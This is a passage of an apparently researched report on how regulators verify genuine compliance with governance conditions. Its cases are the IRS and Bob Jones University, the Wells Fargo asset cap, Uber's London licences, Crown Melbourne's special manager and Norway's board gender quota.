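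Dale (2018) points out in *Revisiting Bob Jones University* that both House sponsors said the IRS could still act against discriminatory schools under its older rules. Congress had therefore kept the condition but blocked funding for a better way to check compliance. The objection about false accusations was good, but the revised plan partly met it, and a school below the threshold could still have defended itself.

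In Mississippi, by contrast, the IRS was acting under a court order, which the court that had decided *Green* tightened in 1980. A Mississippi school that had opened or expanded around the time of desegregation now had to produce clear and convincing evidence that its own policies were not the reason it had no Black pupils. Randolph Thrower, who had been IRS commissioner in 1970, complained that one branch of government was forbidding the agency to act while another was ordering it to.

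Black parents in other states could not get the same order because the Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Wright* (1984) that they lacked *standing*, the personal stake needed to sue (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). The IRS nevertheless extended the Mississippi approach nationwide in the mid-1980s. *Private School Update*, by Berkovsky, Megosh and colleagues, three of them IRS staff, describes the published policy as a minimum. A school with a history of discrimination must also show by objective evidence that something other than discrimination explains its lack of minority pupils. This requirement is close to Judge Keady's 1974 test and sets no enrolment quota.

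The Tax Court approved the approach in the 1990 case of Calhoun Academy, which had opened when the local public schools were desegregating and had never enrolled a Black pupil or employed a Black teacher. The IRS's *Determination Letter 1033039* (2010) revoked the exemption of a school that had adopted a nondiscrimination policy and reported some outreach and some minority pupils, but had no Black teachers or administrators. *Determination Letter 1036024* (2010) describes a second school, which was founded around the time of court-ordered desegregation and had blamed Black families for its low Black enrolment. Enforcement remained slow, and the IRS was still finding such schools forty years after it announced its policy.

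The nondiscrimination notice has become easier to publish. Since 2019, the IRS has allowed private schools to post it on their own websites (*Private Schools Can Post Nondiscrimination Notice on Website*, 2019).

### Bob Jones University

Most of these schools said that they did not discriminate, but Bob Jones University in Greenville, South Carolina, openly defended its rule. The university opened in Florida in 1927, belonged to no denomination, and by the 1970s taught about 5,000 students, from kindergarten to graduate school. Its leaders believed that the Bible forbids people of different races to date or marry, and the government accepted that the belief was sincere.

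The university admitted no Black students before 1971. From then on it accepted Black applicants who were married, and unmarried ones who had worked there for at least four years. On 29 May 1975 it opened admission to all other unmarried Black applicants, but adopted disciplinary rules to keep the races apart. It would expel any student who dated or married someone of another race, belonged to a group that advocated interracial marriage, or encouraged others to break the dating rules.

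The tax dispute began on 30 November 1970, when the IRS wrote that it would challenge the exemption of schools that discriminated in admissions. The university sued to stop the IRS, but in 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer generally must pay a tax before challenging it in court. The IRS formally revoked the exemption in January 1976, with effect from 1 December 1970. The university then paid $21 in federal unemployment tax on one employee and sued for a refund. The government counterclaimed for about $490,000.

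Bob Jones University won at trial. Chapman (1978), in *Bob Jones University v. United States*, held that the university was mainly a religious body, so a policy about discrimination in education did not apply to it. The judge also thought that the dating rules were the direct practice of a religious belief, and that the government was penalising the university for that belief. An appeal court reversed his decision by two votes to one in 1980.

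The government changed its position on 8 January 1982, while the case was before the Supreme Court. President Reagan's Treasury announced that the tax code gave the IRS no power to refuse exemptions on these grounds. It began the process of restoring the exemptions of the university and Goldsboro Christian Schools in North Carolina, which had never admitted a Black pupil. Ten days later, after a public outcry, Reagan sent Congress a bill that would have explicitly granted the IRS this power. An appeal court blocked the restoration of exemptions to discriminatory schools, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Discriminatory Religious Schools and Tax Exempt Status* (1982). Because the government would no longer defend the IRS's reading of the law, the justices appointed William Coleman, a former transport secretary, to do so.

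In May 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against both schools by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Burger reasoned, much as the *Green* judges had, that an organisation exempt under section 501(c)(3) must serve a public purpose and must not act against established public policy, and that racial discrimination in education violates a fundamental policy. The university argued that it now admitted all races and applied its dating rules to everyone. Burger answered that penalising people for associating with someone of another race is itself racial discrimination. He accepted that losing the exemption would substantially affect religious schools, but said that it would not stop them from following their beliefs and that the government's interest in ending discrimination outweighed the burden.

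Burger also relied on the fact that Congress had known of the IRS's policy for more than a decade without overturning it, and had passed the similar rule for social clubs in 1976. Justice Rehnquist, the one dissenter, agreed that Congress could deny exemptions to such schools but thought it had not done so. In his view, a vigorous debate that produced no statute did not amount to approval.

Justice Powell voted with the majority but disliked its reasoning. He doubted that every exempt body could show that it was in harmony with the public interest, and he valued tax exemptions partly because they support groups with sharply conflicting views. Burger's opinion does limit the power to cases where there is "no doubt" that the organisation's activities violate fundamental policy. Dale found 35 years later that officials and courts had rarely applied the power to anything except race.

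The university kept its dating rule for another 17 years and went without the exemption. In February 2000 George W. Bush spoke on the campus while running for president, and his opponents attacked him for it. On 3 March the university's president, Bob Jones III, announced on the television programme *Larry King Live* that it had dropped the rule. The university apologised for its past racial policies in 2008 but did not regain its tax exemption until 2017.

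### What the tax penalty achieved

The best evidence that the tax penalty changed Bob Jones University's conduct is that the university twice opened its admissions to a limited extent, though the second opening also coincided with other legal pressures. The first came in 1971, soon after the IRS's letter. The second came six weeks after the IRS gave notice that it proposed to revoke the exemption, but Chapman found that the university was responding to a court decision that made it unlawful for private schools to refuse pupils because of race. The university could not escape that duty by paying tax. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights also mentions a ruling through which the university lost its federal veterans' assistance. Because the three pressures came so close together, nobody can say how much the tax threat added.

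The dating rule is a clearer case. The university kept the rule for nearly 30 years after losing its tax exemption over it, counting from December 1970, when the revocation took effect. It then dropped the rule within about a month of a damaging national news story, but went 17 more years without the exemption. This suggests that it did not value the exemption very highly, though legal obstacles may have made it hard to get back.

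The sums were small enough to make that plausible. The government's counterclaim for 1971 to 1975 came to about $98,000 a year, or roughly $20 per student. That leaves out income tax and any gifts the university lost because donors could not deduct them. Gruber expected most schools in this position to survive, since they made little profit to tax and could raise fees to replace lost donations.

A school less opposed to integration might respond differently. Judge Keady found that Christ Episcopal Day School in Mississippi had adopted its open policy as a direct result of the *Green* case, and he still judged the school nondiscriminatory. The tax rule may have given the boards of other such schools a reason to adopt a policy they did not strongly oppose. In *Allen v. Wright*, the Supreme Court called it speculative whether losing an exemption would make any particular school change its policy.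 The justices were deciding whether the parents could sue and had not heard evidence on the point, but the history gives little reason to be more confident that it would.

The government also had the narrower aim of no longer subsidising segregation. The penalty achieved this wherever the IRS applied it, even if the school changed nothing. Bob Jones University, for example, kept its rule after 1983 but without the subsidy. If the Commission's estimate was right, the policy failed at thousands of other schools, which continued to segregate and kept their subsidy because their paperwork was in order.

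Liekweg suggested that a government that wanted to end discrimination in private schools, rather than just withdraw its own support for it, might do better with fines or a new right for families to sue. That seems right for schools that valued their discriminatory rule more than the money.

### How to tell the two kinds of compliance apart

Evidence of change is useful if an organisation that has not changed would find it hard to produce. A regulator can look for such evidence in several places, each with its own weakness.

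The most telling evidence of change is a decision that went against the organisation's interest. A school that excludes Black pupils can publish a non-discrimination notice for the price of an advertisement, but it is unlikely to give up a large donor who objects to admitting them. An inspector at a bank can ask which profitable loans the risk committee refused, and an inspector at an AI company can ask which releases its safety policy delayed. Organisations will offer their best example, so the inspector should ask for the full list of cases. If a committee has approved all 200 proposals it considered, they may all have been sound, but the committee deserves a closer look. Approving every proposal on a short list is less revealing, since a new committee may not yet have faced a hard case.

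Budgets and staff are easier to check. An inspector can find out who is responsible for the rule, how much of their time it takes, whether they can see the relevant records, and whom they report to. Kalev and colleagues' results support looking for a responsible person before a training course. For a private school, the equivalent would be money spent on recruiting Black pupils or on scholarships for them, which the 1980 Mississippi order listed as acceptable evidence. However, spending is better evidence of effort than of effect, and even a large, expensive department can be cosmetic if it has no power to stop anything.

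Where a condition requires a procedure, the inspector should ask how often people use it and what happens when they do. If a complaints office receives no complaints, employees may be content or they may be afraid to complain. To help tell which, the inspector can ask a sample of employees whether they know of the office and would use it, and check whether people who did complain still work there a year later. In a school with a racial nondiscrimination policy, records of which families enquired, applied, received an offer and enrolled show where Black applicants drop out. If many apply but few get in, the school is probably not following its policy. If none apply, the policy may be genuine but ineffective, and more inspection of the admissions office will not help.

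Outcomes are the hardest evidence to fake, but they can reflect chance as well as conduct. In a community that is 10% minority, Kurtz's test would have required 2% minority enrolment. In a school of 50 pupils that is one child, so the school could have failed because one family moved away. A school that still excluded minority pupils in practice could also have passed by recruiting one or two. It is safer to treat a poor outcome as a reason to investigate than as proof. Judge Keady did this by considering enrolment together with the school's founding date and then letting the school respond. Comparing similar organisations, or the same one over several years, also reduces the effect of chance.

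Unannounced checks can detect organisations that comply only while someone is watching. American fair-housing groups have long sent pairs of testers, alike except for race, to ask about the same flat. A regulator could test school admissions in the same way, using two families with similar children. Inspectors need legal authority for more intrusive visits, and in the United States section 7611 of the tax code restricts how the IRS may examine church-run schools, as its examination manual explains (IRS 2003).

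*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to pay for a yearly audit and chose their own auditors, who reported many readings just under the legal limit. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team re-measure some of the same chimneys. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited also cut their pollution. Because the experiment made all three changes together, it cannot show how much the repeat measurements achieved alone.

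## Holding back growth, renewal or control until governance improves

A regulator that finds serious governance failures at a large company can revoke its licence, but doing so hurts customers and employees who did nothing wrong. It can impose a fine, but the company may pay it without changing how it operates. Some regulators have instead let a company keep operating under a restriction, which they lift once its governance improves. The US Federal Reserve stopped the bank Wells Fargo from growing. In London, the licensing authority and the courts gave Uber short licences instead of the usual five-year ones. The Australian state of Victoria gave an outsider power over the management of the Crown Melbourne casino.

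### The limit on Wells Fargo's size

In September 2016 Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts in customers' names without asking them. The bank later put the number of unauthorised accounts at about 3.5 million, according to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee. It had also charged car-loan customers for insurance they did not need, and it acknowledged that at least 27,000 of them may have lost their cars as a result.

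The House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020) blames Wells Fargo's structure and leadership. The bank told the heads of its business lines to "run it like you own it", and it had no integrated system for managing risk across the company. From 2013 to 2017 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, asked it in confidential letters to fix this, without success.

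On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could still take deposits and make loans within that limit. The Fed's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) gave the bank 60 days to submit two plans. One had to set out how the board would oversee senior managers and hold them to account, including through their pay. The other had to set out how the bank would better manage the risks of breaking the law and of losing money through faulty processes, and how it would review its compensation of customers it had harmed.

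The order also required two reviews by outside experts. The first, due by 30 September 2018, would check the improvements once the bank had adopted and implemented the plans. The second would assess whether the changes worked and would last, once they had become part of ordinary business. Of the two, only the first was required before the cap could be lifted. The rest of the order would stay in force longer.

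Every director had to sign the order, and the bank gave up its right to challenge it in court. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), released with the order, announced that the bank would replace four directors that year. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out that the order did not require this. The Fed's influence over the board therefore went further than its published conditions.

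### Why the first outside review came six years late

Wells Fargo submitted its first plans on time, in April 2018. The Fed found them so incomplete that its staff could not evaluate them. After two extensions, the bank submitted revised plans in October. The Fed rejected those too in March 2019, citing missing elements, errors and "illogical timeframes".

The bank had chosen the September 2018 deadline itself. Fed staff doubted it was realistic, and the bank's internal audit staff warned that the timetable left too little time to check whether the fixes worked. Managers kept to the timetable because the board expected them to meet the deadline.

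Emails obtained by the House Financial Services Committee suggest that the bank's leaders cared more about lifting the cap than about fixing the problems. In June 2018 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, asked the Fed for more time to prepare a "robust response", but two days earlier he had told three directors that his team could meet the existing deadline. He wanted the extension partly to persuade the Fed that the bank was not fixated on the cap. He also wanted to give a new chief risk officer time to read the plans, so that she would be less likely to recommend fundamental changes. The two directors who replied, Elizabeth Duke and James Quigley, thought his reasoning was sound.

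In another exchange, a senior executive proposed a single plan to satisfy the Fed and two other regulators, whose orders overlapped. Sloan worried that this would in effect give each agency a veto over lifting the cap. In January 2019 Fed staff noted that the bank's leaders still seemed to be shaping their reforms around removing the cap by the end of the year.

Democratic and Republican staff published separate reports on the bank in March 2020. Both criticised the board for letting managers repeatedly submit poor plans, and found that the bank had relied heavily on outside consultants to write them. The Republican staff concluded that Wells Fargo was no closer to complying when Sloan resigned in March 2019 than when he took over in 2016. The parties disagreed about the remedy. Maxine Waters, the Democrat who chaired the committee, had long argued that the bank was too big to manage and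 that regulators should break it up. The Republicans thought it was "grossly mismanaged" and that better managers could fix it. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Two Wells Fargo Board Members Resign in Response to Congressional Pressure* recounts that Duke, who chaired the board, and Quigley resigned within days of the reports.

The Democratic staff also criticised the regulators, saying that years of confidential letters had left customers unaware of the risk they faced and the bank with little reason to hurry.

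Charles Scharf, an outsider, became chief executive in October 2019 and submitted a third set of plans in September 2020. The Fed had accepted them by February 2021, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Scores First Win in Long Road to Asset Cap Freedom* (2021). The bank then had to carry them out. Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* describes thousands of new staff mapping the bank's processes and looking for gaps. In one branch, a manager following up a customer's complaint had found unopened deposit bags in a closet. They had piled up because the bank had no adequate system for making sure staff processed them promptly. Each executive who fixed a problem had to defend the work before an internal panel, which scored it from 1 to 100 and sent weak work back.

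The wording of the order caused further delay. The bank and the Fed spent months agreeing on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan.

Wells Fargo sent the Fed the first outside review in September 2024. The Fed voted to remove the cap on 30 May 2025 and announced the decision on 3 June. The cap had lasted seven years and four months. The bank spent about three years of that time producing acceptable plans, and three and a half years carrying them out and getting the outside review. The Fed then took about eight months to decide. It ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after the second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

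An earlier restriction on Wells Fargo worked much faster. In 2016 the bank twice failed to produce an adequate "living will", a plan for how the authorities could wind it down in a crisis. The Fed barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up new international units, and within months the bank submitted a plan that passed. A competent team can rewrite a plan in a few months, but the 2018 order required changes to thousands of working processes, so it was always likely to take longer.

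### What the cap cost

Nobody seems to have expected the cap to become so expensive. Levitt reports that more analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them in the months after the Fed imposed the cap.

Bloomberg's estimates of the profit Wells Fargo lost because of its asset cap rose from $4 billion in August 2020 to $36 billion in February 2025 and $39 billion when the cap ended. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) explains that the first estimate assumes the bank's assets would have grown as fast as its competitors' and earned similar returns. The last estimate averages about $5.3 billion a year, which is a quarter of the bank's 2025 profit and far more than its $185 million penalty in 2016.

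An estimate in Refinitiv (2023) puts the bank's lost profit at $6.5 billion a year, assuming it would have earned about 1% a year on the assets the cap kept it from adding. Investors had typically valued the bank at 11 times its expected yearly profit, which implies that the cap had reduced its market value by about $70 billion.

These estimates are rough, partly because a bank recovering from a scandal might have grown more slowly than its rivals anyway. More than five years into the cap, Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" at the time because of weak loan demand and the trend in deposits, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. On the other hand, Bloomberg's method leaves out what the bank spent on reform and any customers it lost permanently. Rivals' assets grew by 18.5% to 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells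 Fargo's barely changed, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

The cap hurt customers as well as shareholders. When the pandemic began in 2020, the government asked banks to arrange emergency loans for small businesses. Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion before it reached the cap. The Fed relaxed the cap for these loans, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out, and its small-business customers were furious.

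Fear of a similar cap also affected other banks. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether the bank was under a secret cap. She answered vaguely, and Citigroup's shares had fallen 5% by the time she clarified that it was not.

### Whether Wells Fargo changed, and why

The bank changed its formal governance. Before the order, it had separated the roles of chair and chief executive and brought in six new independent directors in 2017, according to Wells Fargo (2018). After the order, it built a much larger risk department. When it announced the end of the cap, the Federal Reserve (2025) said it had relied on its own assessment of the bank's governance as well as the outside review.

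Outsiders cannot easily check that assessment because the Federal Reserve's two-page *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* finds the conditions met without describing the evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Waters asked the Fed to reverse its decision, or at least to give Congress five years of examination reports. Their letter, published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), lists regulators' actions against the bank in the previous nine months, including one over weak controls on money laundering and a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interests. It also cites a survey in which 84% of branch workers worried about pressure to meet sales goals.

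The survey came from a group that a trade union had set up to campaign on conditions in banking, so the respondents may not be typical. Some of the other violations had little to do with fake accounts, and a large bank will always break some rules. But the sales pressure matters because it caused the original scandal. If it has returned, the bank has improved its risk department without fixing the cause of the scandal.

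It is hard to credit the cap with the reforms because the bank's management also changed, and Scharf and his new team made progress where Sloan had not. The cap probably helped bring about that change, since the Fed kept rejecting Sloan's plans and his failure to get the cap lifted was public. But Sloan had also faced intense criticism from Congress, and another regulator had rebuked the bank on the day he testified there.

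Politics may have affected when the Fed lifted the cap, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decision. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and seven enforcement actions against the bank ended in less than five months that year, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. But the bank had submitted its outside review before the election, and Schroeder and Anand report that the Fed's governors voted unanimously to lift the cap. President Biden had appointed four of the seven governors, including Michael Barr, a strict supervisor whom the new administration had wanted to replace as head of bank supervision. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited management, the board and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue.

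### Uber's short licences in London

Transport for London (TfL) may license a minicab operator only if the operator is a "fit and proper person". Uber's London company received its first five-year licence in 2012. When this expired in May 2017, TfL judged the company fit but renewed the licence for only four months while it made further enquiries. On 22 September it refused another renewal.

TfL gave three main reasons, which Uber's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018) summarises. It believed Uber had misled it about how the company accepted bookings and had given the High Court inaccurate information. It thought Uber had not been open about Greyball, software that Uber companies abroad had allegedly used to evade officials. It also found that Uber lacked corporate responsibility on safety, including in how it reported possible crimes to the police.

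At first Uber attacked the decision and collected almost a million signatures in its support. By the time of its appeal in June 2018, it accepted that TfL had been right. It had appointed an independent chair, Laurel Powers-Freeling, replaced senior managers and rewritten its policies.

A licensing appeal in London is a complete rehearing. The magistrate considers the company as it is on the day of the hearing, using evidence the regulator may never have seen. Uber could keep operating during the appeal. In effect, TfL's refusal gave Uber nine months to reform or lose one of its most important markets. By the hearing, TfL no longer opposed a licence, though it tested Uber's evidence.

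In its written argument, Uber asked for an 18-month licence, saying that its past mistakes had left doubts that only time would settle. The chief magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, gave it 15 months and ordered it to pay TfL's legal costs of £425,000. She criticised its old attitude as "grow the business come what may" (HuffPost UK, *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London*). The conditions included an independently verified progress report every six months (Rosehill, 2018, *Why Uber Got A 15 Month Licence To Run In London*). Uber also had to tell TfL about data breaches.

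A group of taxi drivers challenged this decision in the High Court and lost in 2019 (Local Government Lawyer, *London cabbies fail in High Court challenge to grant of 15-month licence*). Even for a short licence, Uber had to be fit when Arbuthnot decided the appeal, and a promise to become fit later would not have been enough. The short term meant that TfL would soon reassess Uber.

Transport for London (TfL) found a serious safety problem in Uber's systems. A change had let unauthorised drivers upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts, and at least 14,000 trips had taken place with someone other than the driver the passenger had booked. In September 2019 TfL extended Uber's licence by two months, and on 25 November it refused to renew it.

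Uber appealed again and won in Westminster Magistrates' Court in September 2020, in *Uber London Limited v Transport for London*. It did not dispute evidence that it had repeatedly broken rules and licence conditions during its probation, seriously compromising public safety. But the judge, Tanweer Ikram, found that Uber had since fixed the failings, and he held that fitness to hold a licence is "not a test of perfection", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Uber and the fit and proper person test*. He considered the number of breaches, their effect on safety and the public's confidence in licensing. He gave Uber an 18-month licence. TfL itself then granted a 30-month licence in March 2022 and renewed it in 2024.

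TfL refused Uber a licence in 2017 mainly because it doubted the company's honesty and sense of responsibility, which a new chair and new managers could plausibly improve. It refused again in 2019 because of a problem in the software that checked who was driving, which the new board had not prevented. A regulator that looked only at the governance reforms would have been satisfied too soon.

The case is also weak evidence that the refusal caused those reforms. Before TfL's decision, Uber's parent company had recruited a new global chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who arrived with a mandate to change how the company behaved. Uber had also written to TfL in August 2017 promising better governance in London, although by then it was on a four-month licence and had good reason to make promises. Uber said that the refusal led to intense reflection and sped up the reforms, which is believable,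 but it was appealing for its licence and had an incentive to say so. Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, claimed that London had forced Uber to overhaul how it operated (Mayor of London, 2018).

### Crown Melbourne and the special manager

Crown Melbourne is the only casino in the Australian state of Victoria. In October 2021 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to demand evidence, found it unsuitable to hold its licence. Commissioner Ray Finkelstein, a former judge, called its conduct illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative. He found that Crown had facilitated money laundering, underpaid casino tax and let customers gamble for very long periods. It had also helped Chinese customers get around their country's currency controls by recording gambling money as hotel charges.

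Finkelstein nevertheless advised against cancelling the licence at once, because that would have harmed employees, suppliers and the state's economy. Victoria instead gave Crown about two years to reform under a *special manager*, Stephen O'Bryan, a barrister who had led the state's anti-corruption commission. The government chose him and Crown paid for him. He could attend board meetings, see the company's records and give it binding directions, so Crown's directors no longer had the final say in running the casino.

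Under the law, Crown would lose its licence at the end of the process unless the state's gambling regulator was clearly satisfied that the company had become suitable to hold it.

O'Bryan delivered his final report around the end of 2023. In March 2024 the regulator found Crown suitable, but directed it to finish its reform programme.

By then Crown had replaced its board and most of its senior managers. From December 2023, the state required customers at Crown's gaming machines to use a card that recorded their play and set limits on it. With this rule, the government required a particular change on the casino floor instead of relying on better governance to produce the result it wanted.

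Crown also got a new owner in June 2022, when the American investment firm Blackstone bought its parent company for A$8.9 billion, ending the influence of James Packer, the largest shareholder. Having spent that much, Blackstone had a strong reason to protect the licence. Crown was also under pressure in two other states and had to pay penalties, including A$80 million in Victoria over the disguised payments and A$120 million over its treatment of gamblers. The special manager could observe the reforms and push them along, but because of these other pressures, nobody can say how far Crown would have reformed without him.

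Later in 2024 the regulator fined Crown A$2 million for letting people who had formally excluded themselves from the casino gamble there. The fine was much smaller than the earlier penalties, and the failure was much narrower than those the royal commission had found. But Crown had again failed to protect gamblers, and such failures had been one of the main reasons for finding it unsuitable.

### Why none of these companies had to close

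All three companies had become difficult to replace before the authorities acted. By 2018 Uber had about 48,000 registered drivers in London, and 3.6 million people had used it over a 12-week period. Wells Fargo served one in three American households. Crown ran Victoria's only casino and was one of the state's largest employers. Closing any of them would have seriously harmed people who had no part in the misconduct.

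This weakens the threat to revoke a licence, because a company that knows it is hard to replace can expect another chance. A regulator can more easily impose and maintain a partial restriction. The Fed kept the cap on Wells Fargo for seven years, but it could hardly have kept the bank closed even for several weeks.

The three restrictions pressured the companies in different ways. The cap on Wells Fargo cost the bank more the longer it lasted, so the bank could not resolve it with a single payment. Uber lost little day-to-day business because it could keep operating during its appeals, but it faced repeated hearings at which it might lose its licence. Crown kept its revenue but lost control over its decisions.

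| | Wells Fargo | Uber in London | Crown Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | No growth in total assets | Short licences with conditions | Outsider with power to direct the company |
| Who decided on release | The Federal Reserve | Magistrates, later TfL | The state gambling regulator |
| If nobody reached a decision | The cap stayed | Uber kept operating during its appeal | Crown lost its licence |
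| Time to release | 7 years 4 months for the cap, 8 years 1 month for the order | 4 years 6 months from first refusal to 30-month licence | 2 years 5 months from finding to release |

The third row helps to explain the difference in speed. Delay cost Wells Fargo money but never threatened its existence, and the Fed could grant extensions at its discretion. Crown would lose everything if it wasn't ready by a fixed date. A hard deadline is also risky, because if Crown had been nearly ready in March 2024, the regulator would have had to choose between closing a large business and approving it too early. The three cases are too few and too different to show which approach works better. Wells Fargo, for instance, had far more to repair than a single casino.

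### Who chose the reviewer and who paid

All three companies paid for at least part of the checks on them, but they had different amounts of control over who did the checking.

Wells Fargo hired its own outside reviewers, but the Fed had to approve them and the scope of their work. The Fed could order more reviews if the results were unsatisfactory, and it made its own assessment before lifting the cap. These safeguards matter because a firm that wants more work from a bank has a reason to please it, just as the auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please the factories that hired them.

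Uber had to supply independently verified reports, and presumably arranged and paid for the verification itself. But TfL also carried out its own checks, and the magistrates heard witnesses from both sides. In Melbourne, Crown paid but the government appointed O'Bryan, so he did not depend on the company for his position. He could also demand information that an ordinary consultant would have had to request.

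Having the company pay the reviewer is less worrying if someone else chooses the reviewer and decides whether they stay. It also spares taxpayers the cost of supervising a company that has misbehaved. However, a reviewer with power to direct the company may end up judging the results of their own instructions. Victoria reduced this risk by leaving the final decision to the regulator.

### Documents or working practice

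None of the three release tests was only about documents, but each combined paperwork and practice differently.

The Fed required Wells Fargo to produce acceptable plans before it could move on. This took three years, during which the bank produced what another regulator called a "plan for a plan". In September 2018 a senior executive worried that the firm was building risk programmes instead of managing its risks. Insisting on a good plan still had some value, because a bank that cannot describe its problems is unlikely to fix them. But a regulator could ask for a short plan and early repairs to the worst processes, and let the company revise the plan as it learned more.

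Before lifting the cap, the Fed then checked whether the bank had put its plans into practice. It gave up its strongest means of pressure before the completion of a second review, which covered whether the improvements worked and would last. This order is defensible because a bank that is not growing cannot show that its controls will cope with growth, and the Fed kept the power to impose new restrictions. Raising the limit in steps, say by 5% a year, and lifting it entirely only after the second review would have been safer.

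The magistrates in London applied a broad test of Uber's fitness at the time of the hearing, so they could consider anything relevant, from its board to its software. But a company is likely to be on its best behaviour just before a hearing, and in 2018 Uber had only nine months of reform to show. The short licence partly made up for this because Uber had to return for another examination. By 2020 Ikram could weigh Uber's record on probation, including its breaches.

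Crown's special manager was best placed to see how the company worked in practice, because he could watch it make decisions over two years. He could see whether directors questioned managers and what happened when a profitable activity conflicted with the rules. But Crown knew throughout that he was watching and that its licence depended on his report.

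## Measured effects on companies, charities and hospitals

When a government imposes the same governance condition on hundreds or thousands of organisations at once, researchers can compare the organisations it affected most with those it affected least. The histories of one bank, one minicab company and one casino cannot show how much a condition usually changes, but these comparisons come closer. Researchers have made them for Norway's quota for women on company boards and for several conditions on American charities and hospitals.

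### Norway's quota for women on boards

A Norwegian limited company can be public (an ASA) or private (an AS). Only an ASA can list its shares on the Oslo Stock Exchange, and in return it must follow stricter rules on capital, accounts and governance. In December 2003 parliament added a rule setting a minimum number of women and men on ASA boards. A board of three must have at least one of each, a board of four or five at least two, a board of six to eight at least three, and a board of nine at least four. On larger boards each sex must hold at least 40% of the seats.

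Parliament passed the quota with a promise to cancel it if companies complied voluntarily by 2005. They did not. Women made up 15% of directors that December, when the cabinet brought the quota into force. Existing companies had two years to comply or face forced dissolution. Statistics Norway's *Twice as many PLC fulfil the gender demands* (2007) shows that 38% of privately owned ASAs met the quota halfway through that period, double the share a year earlier.

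Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022) report in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* that all the companies still covered by the quota had complied by April 2008. They count 104 women among 2,042 ASA directors (5%) in 2001 and 581 among 1,500 (39%) in 2008. The state gave 72 companies two extra months to comply and never had to dissolve any.

Companies also adjusted the size of their boards. The quota requires half the seats to go to each sex on a board of four or six, but only two seats to each sex on a board of five. The share of ASAs with four or six directors fell from 37% to 19% between 2001 and 2008, while the share with five rose from 26% to 43%.

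### How many companies left to avoid the quota

An ASA could also escape the quota by becoming an AS. The number of ASAs fell from 554 in 2003 to 229 in 2021, according to Kilden's *Gender quotas on corporate boards?* (2023). Cathrine Seierstad, a professor of management quoted there, doubts that the quota was the reason.

The best-known evidence that companies changed their legal form to avoid Norway's gender quota comes from Bøhren and Staubo (2013), in *Does mandatory gender balance work?*. They followed 309 public limited companies (ASAs) that existed in 2002, leaving out any that later merged, failed or left for unrelated reasons. By 2008 just over half had become private limited companies (ASs), which the quota did not cover. Companies with few women directors were more likely to switch, and listed companies had 69% lower odds of switching than unlisted ones. The number of unlisted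 ASAs fell by 49%, while the number of listed ones rose by 11%. This fits the earlier model of an organisation's choice, since an unlisted company gave up little by changing its form, whereas a listed one would have lost access to the stock market.

Eckbo and colleagues dispute that the quota caused these departures. They searched company news and found that every listed company outside finance that left the exchange did so through a takeover or bankruptcy. Between 2002 and 2009, 156 unlisted companies also changed legal form without giving a reason. But the companies furthest from meeting the quota were not significantly more likely to leave in any given year than the others, so chance could easily explain the difference.

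This test compares companies only within the same year, so it would miss any year in which the quota made all of them more likely to leave. The paper's yearly counts suggest that this happened in 2006 and 2007, as the deadline approached. From 2002 to 2005, an average of 8.6% of the unlisted companies changed form each year. The rate rose to 16.6% in 2006 and 2007, then fell back to 8.7% in the next two years. At the earlier rate, about 27 companies would have left in 2006 and 2007, but 52 did.

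The quota may therefore have driven out about 25 unlisted companies in those two years. This estimate could be too low, because the quota had been in the news since February 2002 and some companies may have left early. It is still far below the number one might infer from the fall in the total number of ASAs.

### What the quota did to company value

In 2012 the economists Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar published an influential estimate of what the quota cost shareholders. They used an *event study*, which measures how far share prices depart from their usual relationship with the market when news breaks. On 22 February 2002 the trade minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, unexpectedly backed a quota in an interview. Over the five days around the interview, companies with no women directors lost an average of 3.5% of their value. Ahern and Dittmar also estimated that the quota later reduced such companies'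 *Tobin's Q*, a measure of market value relative to assets, by 20% or more.

Eckbo and colleagues found several problems with this. Gabrielsen withdrew his support for the quota the day after the interview, and share prices fell on the first trading day after that. If the fall was related to the quota, investors were reacting to news that made the quota less likely.

Share prices also tend to move together, so a hundred companies falling on the same day are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers treated the companies as a single portfolio, the fall was no longer statistically significant. They then examined five announcements that made the quota more likely, using between 132 and 146 listed companies each time. Only one announcement produced a significant reaction, which was a rise. Parliament also approved a huge gas project that day, and shares in foreign oil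 companies listed in Oslo rose too.

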